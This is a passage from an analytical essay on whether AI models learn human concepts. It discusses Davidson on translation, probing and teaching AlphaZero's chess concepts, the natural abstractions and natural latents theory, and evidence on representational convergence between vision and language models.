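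Davidson argued that the idea of a complete failure of translation makes no sense. To treat sounds as speech, a listener has to credit the speaker with specific beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without translating some of the speaker's words. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he held that an interpreter can attribute one belief to a speaker only along with many others, and must find that the speaker largely agrees with the interpreter. If so, nobody could judge that someone else had radically different concepts. People who report striking differences explain them in their own language, as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf did when he described the supposedly alien metaphysics of Hopi in English.

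One might try to show that an untranslatable language exists by going through an intermediate one. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, which Saturnians can translate. Davidson replied that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating. If a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we might wonder whether we had understood correctly. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they ask one model to describe another's features.

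To apply the argument to method B, suppose someone claims that one of its nameless components is a concept beyond human understanding. They have to show that it is a concept and not noise by saying which inputs it groups together and what the model does with the grouping. That description is already a partial translation, so the component looks less alien as they collect more evidence that it is a concept.

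Pierucci and colleagues would reply that researchers can locate and manipulate a feature before they understand it. This answers the strongest version of the objection well, because Davidson's argument is about speech and belief, and a feature doesn't have to be either. For example, researchers could have intervened on the network that adds by trigonometry and found that certain directions were essential without recognising the trigonometry.

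Davidson's argument still limits what such experiments can establish. They could show that a feature groups certain inputs together, that it has certain effects, and that nobody has yet seen what the inputs have in common, but not that nobody ever will. Language models write in human languages, so a complete failure of translation is very unlikely. A partial failure is more plausible, in which people understand most of what a model represents but can't make sense of some features.

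Even if people truly can't translate a model's concept into their own language now, they may be able to later. *Schemes and Rudiments*, a reply to Davidson, argues that his principle of translatability conflicts with how people acquire languages and how languages evolve. Children learn concepts they couldn't have put into words beforehand, and adults might learn some of a model's concepts in the same way.

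### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess provides the best evidence on whether people can learn a model's concepts. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it could not have copied human ideas. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a prediction of the game's result. The search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

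In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took concepts from Stockfish, a chess engine with human chess knowledge written into its code, and added 116 of their own. The concepts included king safety, piece mobility, and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Because a program could calculate the labels, they had at least 50,000 positions to train each probe on. They also tested how well linear probes could predict each concept from the raw board and from the network before training.

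Probes on the trained network could predict many of the concepts, often much better than these baselines. Most of the improvement came after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of each kind of piece. The formula's piece values approached those that human players use. People and AlphaZero evidently arrived at some of the same concepts because those concepts are useful for chess.

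For most concepts, the probes' scores rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off or fell after about the tenth of twenty layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list of concepts mainly covered the earlier layers. They also split the activations into additive parts without using labels, but couldn't explain most of the parts from the later layers.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

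In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the grandmaster study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched these later layers for concepts that people might lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one much stronger than the other, chose different moves, taking these positions from the program's own games. Such positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

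For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with several inferior lines. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred this line because some concept was more present in it. If $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in an inferior line, they looked for a direction $v$ with

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

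Many directions may satisfy this condition, so they chose one with few non-zero entries. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece. This stage uses no labels, but the method can only find concepts that correspond to a single direction and help to choose a plan.

The next stage tested whether a concept could be taught. Schut and colleagues collected positions that exemplified the concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned much more from examples of the concept. After fifty passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that would have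 taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

The last filter was for novelty. They recorded activations from AlphaZero's network for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. From each set they computed a list of basis directions, $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^{h}$ for human games, and they measured how well the first $k$ directions in each list could rebuild the concept:

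$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every $k$ they tried, meaning that AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. The teachability stage had removed 97.6% of the candidates, and this stage removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 1.75% of the original candidates.

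The novelty filter compares games and doesn't test what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. A concept can also pass even if the difference the filter measures is tiny. The filter is still useful because nobody has to judge whether an idea sounds new. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will make a concept resemble older ones.

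Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried these puzzles unaided, then saw them again with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

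| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

The journal article gives the last player's final score as 7 of 15, but the improvement it reports fits 7 of 16. With that correction, the players together went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

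The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept is one observation, the results they list imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still fairly good evidence of an improvement. Its cause is less certain, because no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, the control used for the student network. Part of the gain may have come from players learning to look for the sort of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves.

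One concept illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. In one puzzle, the obvious move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so in one continuation White can profitably give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who was given these puzzles called that plan "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's calculations and two of four afterwards.

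Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the player. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. They count both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. If a concept is a distinction that someone makes and uses, a new combination can qualify, but it is much closer to human thinking than the phrase "machine-unique knowledge" suggests.

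### Whether deeper layers become less human

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) seems to offer evidence that a chess model can represent positions in ways unfamiliar to people. Lomasov and colleagues examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, and trained probes to detect these concepts at four of the model's 18 layers. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 their accuracy had usually dropped to between 50% and 65%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

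Low accuracy shows only that a probe failed to find the six human concepts, and the layer could contain other concepts that people know. The layers near a chess network's output need to represent how good a move is. If the last layers represented only a move's probability of winning, probes for knight outposts would do no better than chance, even though people understand what a probability of winning is.

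The probes may also have missed concepts that the model does hold, because they were trained on too few examples. The labelled positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, which has about 100 positions for each concept, while McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on at least 50,000. A linear probe on this transformer has 1,024 weights. With so few examples, many different settings of those weights fit the training positions perfectly, and most of them do badly on new positions.

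The two more accurate kinds of probe also read the activation at only one of the 79 tokens that represent a position and a move. A concept could disappear from that token and remain at the others. The third kind read all the tokens, so it might have settled the matter, but it was the least accurate. On ordinary chess positions it averaged between 57% and 67%, compared with 71% to 82% for a standard linear classifier on the single token. It computes

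$$S(R) = \sigma\big(v_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(R^{\top} v_1 + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where $R$ contains the activations at all the tokens, $v_1$ weights the tokens, $v_2$ weights the dimensions, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are adjustable constants, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If $v_1$ selects the single token and $b_1$ is large enough to keep every entry positive, the formula reduces to the standard classifier. This probe could therefore have matched the standard one, and it did worse because training failed to find such a solution. Its low scores say little about what the layers contain.

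Results from AlphaZero support this explanation. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues tested directions for concepts from the same suite on new positions. The directions separated positions correctly 92% of the time at layer 19, the last before the network splits to produce its two outputs, and 90% of the time in a layer that helps to choose the move. The directions could use all 16,384 numbers that these layers compute for the whole board. AlphaZero is a different kind of network, so the transformer may still lose these concepts, but the results show that a strong chess network can keep them.

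The high scores in the early layers are also less informative than they look, because Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with the raw board or an untrained network. A knight outpost depends on where the knight and the pawns stand, so a probe might detect it from a slightly processed copy of the board.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, and the accuracy of the best kind fell from 84% to 72% on knight outposts. They infer that the model had memorised patterns without learning the concepts. But the probes could have picked up accidental features of their training positions, just as Ramaswamy and colleagues' concept vectors changed with the choice of images. Training the probes on Chess960 didn't solve the problem, though there were only 40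 positions for each concept.

### Concepts that people can't express

Some features clearly have a short description but no name, such as the unit that follows $\cos(w_{35}a)$ in the network that adds by trigonometry. The grandmaster study is good, though limited, evidence for features that people can learn with effort. None of the works discussed here demonstrates an alien representation, one that people can't adequately express even after study. Nobody has isolated the concept behind move 37, the example that Hewitt and colleagues gave, in AlphaGo's network, so there is no feature to study as a possible candidate.

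Chance alone could explain why the grandmasters didn't learn some of the concepts. Schut and colleagues found that scores fell for two of the thirteen concepts and stayed the same for three. In one case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn down, but missed the move in a later puzzle for the same concept. If every concept had raised the probability of solving a puzzle from 25% to 46%, the overall rates before and after teaching, about as many scores would have fallen or stayed the same. The teachability filter used a network as the student, so a concept that only networks can learn would have passed it, but the results give no reason to think that any of the concepts was harder to learn than the others.

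A player who solves the puzzles may still be unable to express the concept. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. People often use distinctions that they can't put into words, as when they recognise a face. A concept that a grandmaster can apply but not explain would be learnable but would fail a test that required a written description.

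A concept would be a better candidate for an alien representation if a student network learned it quickly from examples but strong players still couldn't apply it after months with the same examples. The network's success would show that the examples had something in common, so noise would be an unlikely explanation for the players' failure. A better teacher might still be able to teach the players the concept.

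## The natural abstractions hypothesis

Labelled-concept tests would do little harm if models mostly used the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect this, called the *natural abstractions hypothesis*. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that leaves out most details but keeps whatever matters for predicting other things. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict how it will turn the gears next to it. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth suggests that the objects and categories people recognise are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of AI systems would therefore learn them too.

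The hypothesis has three parts:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mathematical one. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described abstraction as "mostly about the structure of the world". Whether a mind's internal organisation comes to reflect that structure is a separate question.

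The hypothesis supports labelled-concept tests only if all three parts hold. Without human-compatibility, models might converge on summaries that people don't use. Models might also not use people's concepts if convergence fails, even if those concepts are excellent summaries. If all three parts hold, people have concepts for most of what a model represents. Let $w$ be that share, and suppose that a benchmark samples those concepts fairly. By the earlier formula for when a ranking is safe, a method that leads by ten percentage points on the benchmark is better overall if $w$ is above 10/11, or about 91%, however badly it does on the remaining features.

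A weaker version of the hypothesis is only that people can learn any natural abstraction, as someone from a hot country quickly learns the concept of snow after seeing it. If so, alien representations would be rare, but this wouldn't justify the benchmark, which tests only for concepts its designers already had.

### Equal predictions from different concepts

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. Two minds can therefore predict equally well without using the same concepts.

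For example, suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1. Alice thinks there is a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, and that each sensor independently reports its position correctly 90% of the time. She expects the sensors to agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Bob doesn't believe in the switch. He thinks the first sensor reports at random and the second copies it 82% of the time. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every pair of reports, so they can't settle their disagreement by watching the sensors. But you can't work out the position of Alice's switch from Bob's model, because Bob explains the second report by the first, and the first report is wrong about the switch 10% of the time.

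The switch is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model of the world uses to explain observations. (Papers that call SAE units "latents" use the word differently.) Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, even if she doesn't know which one he uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

Their answer uses two conditions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world. A latent variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between them if they are independent once its value is known:

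$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

In other words, $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice's switch and the first sensor's report, which Bob uses, both meet this condition.

A latent variable $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can read off from any of several small patches.

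Their main theorem, "mediator determines redund", states that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Intuitively, information present in both parts has to pass through whatever connects them. For two discrete observables, the proof is short. Fix a value of $\Lambda$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. By redundancy, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both always equal $\Lambda'$. Let $p$ be the probability that $\Lambda'$ has some particular value. The probability that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both have this value is $p$ because they are equal, and $p^2$ because they are independent. Then $p = p^2$, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Therefore $\Lambda'$ can have only one value once $\Lambda$ is fixed.

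A *natural latent variable* satisfies both conditions. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator determines it. Bob's latent variable is a mediator by assumption, so it determines Alice's. If both are natural, each determines the other, and they contain the same information.

Only natural latent variables come with this guarantee. $X_1$ always mediates between itself and $X_2$, because once $X_1$ is known, it no longer varies and so can't be correlated with $X_2$. Bob could therefore use $X_1$ as his latent variable or, by the same reasoning, $X_2$. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observable alone determines her latent variable, which is the redundancy condition. Her switch doesn't meet this condition, because neither sensor reveals the switch's position for certain.

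The result also holds approximately. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure, in bits, how far $\Lambda$ falls short of perfect mediation, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the largest uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing one observable. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the left-hand side is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ for someone who knows $\Lambda$.

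### Temperature and coin flips

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent variable. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. The molecules' motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing more about the other. This means temperature also approximately mediates between the chunks. If alien physicists made the same predictions about the two chunks and could explain everything the chunks have in common, one could calculate the temperature from their variables, whatever those were.

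Wentworth and Lorell also give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. Let $\Lambda'$ be the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ exactly. The second batch usually has the same majority, so someone who sees only that batch has an average uncertainty of just 0.058 bits about $\Lambda'$. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits, about $\Lambda'$.

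Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within roughly 0.03. The chance that the bias is within 0.03 of one half is about 6%, and in those cases heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority, which is about one bit of uncertainty. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.06 bits, close to the exact figure.

The majority is not a natural latent variable. If Carol knows only that most flips were heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should still make her expect about 900 in the second, so the majority doesn't account for everything the batches share. The bias comes much closer, because the batches are exactly independent given the bias and either batch gives a good estimate of it.

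### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish any of the three parts of the hypothesis. For example, it doesn't show that natural latent variables are short summaries, since the natural latent variable for two identical copies of a novel is the entire text. Wentworth at first wrote as if his earlier theorems showed that the summaries are short, but he has since acknowledged that they didn't.

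Some systems have no natural latent variable. Alice and Bob's sensors can produce all four pairs of reports, so a function of one report can always equal a function of the other only if both functions are constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the sensors tend to agree. Real cases are mostly approximate, like the coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that if a system has a looser kind of natural latent variable, whose value the observations need not determine, then it also has a strict one, at least approximately. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* describes the problem as still open.

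The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell warn in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that approximate agreement may not be enough. Suppose Alice is certain that two random files of 1,000 bits each are identical, while Bob gives this a probability of $2^{-50}$ and otherwise expects them to be unrelated. By a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Bob's predictions differ from Alice's by about 50 bits, which is small compared with the size of a file. Yet Alice's natural latent variable is the whole content of the file, while Bob's is approximately nothing. One could reply that Alice and Bob don't agree in any ordinary sense, and that a single look at two identical files would change Bob's mind. The example may therefore show that this measure is a poor test of agreement, and two systems that had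 learned from similar data might not differ in this way.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, each with an independent random error of the same typical size. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But one can also describe the system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint shows the side, so the side is no longer redundant. If the errors are normally distributed, the midpoint and the distance are independent, so they share no information to summarise.

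Wentworth answers that physical causes act locally, which strongly favours descriptions that keep distant parts of the world separate. However, physicists routinely use midpoints and distances, which combine the positions of separate objects. It is even less clear what the observables should be for language models. They might be neighbouring words, two halves of a document, or two documents on the same subject, and each choice could make different variables natural. A researcher who scored interpretability methods by whether they found natural latent variables wouldn't need a list of concepts but would still have to choose the observables.

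Even when Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, the function may be hard to compute. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and the product determines both of them, but working back from the product can take a computer impractically long. Linear probes can fail to read even simple functions. In the Othello model, they couldn't read a disc's colour, although it is the product of two quantities that the model tracks. Wentworth agrees that the theory has to cover how minds encode their abstractions as well as what information these contain. Finding such translations in practice overlaps with the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report information it represents internally.

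### From people to models and back

For interpretability, it matters whether the translation runs from people to models or from models to people. Suppose first that Alice is a person and Bob is a model. If her concept is natural, and the model makes the same predictions as she does and fully explains what the observables have in common, then the model's variables determine her concept. So there is some reason to expect a method to find information about natural human concepts in a capable model.

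But the model may represent much more, even every detail of $X_1$, and still meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a benchmark covers most of a model's features, even if every concept in the benchmark is natural.

Suppose that Alice is the model and her latent variable is one of method B's nameless components. If this latent variable is natural, people's latent variables determine it, so they could in principle express it in terms they already have. The theorem guarantees this only if people predict the observables as well as the model does and can fully explain how the observables are related. Interpretability could teach people most where neither condition holds. For example, AlphaZero evaluates chess positions better than grandmasters do, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the grandmasters' concepts cover AlphaZero's.

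Wentworth and Lorell add an informal argument for convergence. Any mediator contains at least the information in a natural latent variable, so a system with limited capacity that must predict one part of the world from another will tend to use natural latent variables as intermediate steps. A natural latent variable also contains everything that each observable determines on its own, so it should be useful to a system whose individual inputs are unreliable. This is a good reason to expect some overlap between capable systems, but it applies only where natural latent variables exist, and a system with spare capacity may still learn other things.

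### Whether concepts depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical forum post, argues that when two systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, even in the same surroundings as one with a colour camera. Systems may also differ in their environments, amount of memory, or goals.

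The post uses an imaginary game on a six-by-six grid of pixels to isolate the effect of goals. Two systems see the whole grid, can flip any pixel between black and white, and must use short programs. One scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. The other scores for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the inner square. It would help the first system to distinguish top from bottom, and the second to distinguish edge from centre. If a benchmark included only the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", a method that correctly described the second system would score zero.

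One could defend the hypothesis by limiting it to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. The post argues that this narrower version is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Wentworth replied that only the environment has to be mostly the same. Systems with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough, just as people came to use infrared and radio waves, which they can't see. Systems with different goals or constraints should converge too, and he said that finding they don't would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. However, this applies only to systems whose goals reward fairly general abilities and that acquire those abilities. Weaker systems use different subsets of the natural abstractions. He expects the natural abstractions to form a discrete set, so even weak systems shouldn't use a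 continuous range of slightly different concepts. A system could manage without natural abstractions, but it would need vastly more computation or data.

This answers the pixel game well, since the game rewards no general ability. Each round also starts from a random pattern, and if the pixels are independent, they share no information for a natural latent variable to summarise. The two sets of categories come from the scoring rules. A commenter on the post pointed out that if both systems played on one board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

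But the condition about general abilities makes the hypothesis harder to test. If two systems use different concepts, a defender can say that at least one of them wasn't general enough, unless someone specifies beforehand how general a system has to be. The hypothesis also doesn't help with models trained for narrower tasks, whose features may reflect their training objective more than the world. And a system can learn another's concepts without having shared them to begin with. People now understand the dance honeybees use to tell one another where to find flowers, but it took researchers years to work out.

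There may also be too many natural abstractions for the hypothesis to predict which ones a model will use. In a forum discussion, Adragna considers a collection of dogs. "Dog" is a natural latent variable for the whole collection, but every subset may have one too, such as whatever the grey three-legged dogs have in common. A collection of 20 dogs has more than a million subsets. One reply is that a summary that applies across more of the world is more likely to be useful, which favours "dog". But someone who owns a grey three-legged dog has reason to care about that narrower group, so which abstractions are useful still depends on the observer's situation. A model's design, training data and goals may also determine which of many natural abstractions it learns. If so, people could in principle understand every feature in the model, but a benchmark could still miss most of them.

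### Concepts at different physical scales

Physics raises doubts about whether there is a single natural set of concepts. Even for a gas, entropy depends on how finely one groups the microscopic states, because Ludwig Boltzmann's definition counts the states that look the same at a larger scale. Temperature also corresponds to different microscopic properties in different systems. In a dilute gas it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules.

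Theories for different scales don't always fit together neatly either. When sunlight passes through the surface of a swimming pool, it forms bright lines on the bottom. A theory that treats light as rays explains where the lines are but predicts that they are infinitely bright. A theory that treats light as waves predicts finite brightness and fine fringes, but physicists still refer to the rays to explain the overall pattern. If much of physics is like this, models trained on data from different scales might form concepts that don't fit together, and one model trained on all the data might end up with a mix of such concepts.

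This argument weakens the claim that summaries like temperature are natural for every observer, since observers who work at different scales have different observables. It doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to whichever observables one has chosen. Temperature can still summarise what two chunks of gas have in common, whatever it consists of microscopically.

Training data may also explain the overlap between human concepts and those that models learn. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, using cameras designed for human eyes. Models would probably learn many human concepts from such data even if those concepts weren't natural.

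Both explanations predict that today's language models share many concepts with humans, so it matters little for evaluating them which explanation is right. The explanations differ more for a model trained on protein structures or particle collisions, where only the natural abstractions hypothesis gives a strong reason to expect human concepts. AlphaZero is an intermediate case. It learned without human games, but people invented chess and had studied it for centuries. Its mix of familiar and unexplained features only partly fits the hypothesis.

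### Evidence and tests

Wentworth originally planned to test the hypothesis by simulating physical systems in detail, computing which information about one part of a system is relevant to distant parts, and checking whether that information forms a short summary that matches a human concept. Computing it directly is usually intractable, which is one reason he turned to theory. He has also run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits.

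In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence for convergence from both infants and neural networks. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. This is strong evidence, but only about people, who have similar brains and senses. Separately trained networks also seem to represent many things in similar ways, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. That would be evidence that models converge with one another, but not that they share human concepts.

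The third kind of evidence is that neural networks seem to contain much structure that people can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell cite research on SAEs to support this. Using this evidence to defend labelled-concept tests would be circular, because the methods behind these findings favour familiar features.

A better test would look for a network's abstractions without specifying them in advance, then compare them with human concepts. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) takes a step toward this, although it doesn't test the hypothesis itself. Normally, an expert proposes a simple high-level model of what a network computes, and researchers check whether the network behaves accordingly. The paper's method instead learns the high-level variables from the network's low-level activity. The paper reports tests on artificial data and on a small network trained on a divisibility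 task.

The researchers then compared the learned variables with concepts they had chosen. One concept had an average correlation of 0.80 with a learned variable. Two others had weaker scores of 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, while control concepts scored at most 0.14. The researchers note that these results are hard to interpret, because a low score might mean that the network had solved the problem in a different way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. They still needed human concepts to judge the result, although the method had found the variables without them. They recommend intervening on the learned variables to test whether they reliably control the network's output. A variable could pass that test even if it matched none of the chosen concepts.

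## Evidence that separately trained models converge

The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that networks will develop similar representations even when their starting weights and training data differ. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that this is already happening and proposed that representations become more alike as networks grow and improve, even when one network learns only from images and another only from text. They expect the networks to approach a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea that people see only shadows of an ideal reality.

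They gave several reasons to expect this. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer to choose from. If there is a best representation, a larger network is also more likely to reach it. They acknowledged that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

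### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks' activations can't be matched entry by entry, because the entries mean different things and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in network $A$. For $n$ items, the neighbour overlap of networks $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

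Here is an invented example with five items and $k = 2$, with the nearest neighbour listed first:

| Item | Neighbours in a vision model | Neighbours in a language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, poodle | 2 |
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, wolf | 2 |
| Poodle | lamb, husky | husky, wolf | 1 |
| Lamb | poodle, husky | wolf, husky | 1 |
| Taxi | lamb, poodle | poodle, husky | 1 |

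The models share seven of ten neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. Unrelated models would have an average overlap of $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here. If we count only the nearest neighbour, the models have the same one only for the wolf, so the overlap is 0.2, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. The two models therefore roughly match on which things are alike, but not on which are most alike.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

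The overlap was low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with the same 1,024 pictures and captions and ten neighbours per item. The vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135, sharing on average between one and two of ten neighbours. That is well above the chance level of about 0.01, but the case for convergence depends mostly on the upward trend.

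### Whether the trend survives calibration

Researchers also use measures that take all the distances between items into account, near and far. The most common is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each network, one makes a table of how similar every pair of items is and subtracts the row and column averages. If the resulting tables are $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert}$$

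This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so a score of 1 means that they have the same pattern.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures without having more in common. One reason is that their activations have more dimensions. When there are few items to compare, chance resemblances add up, so the CKA of two unrelated networks grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. This ratio reached 8 in some of the models they tested. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

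The other reason is depth, because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Researchers therefore usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and keep the best score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances to get a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture went with a random one. They recomputed all the layer comparisons, kept the best score, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated networks would exceed only 5% of the time, and converted each real score $s$ into

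$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

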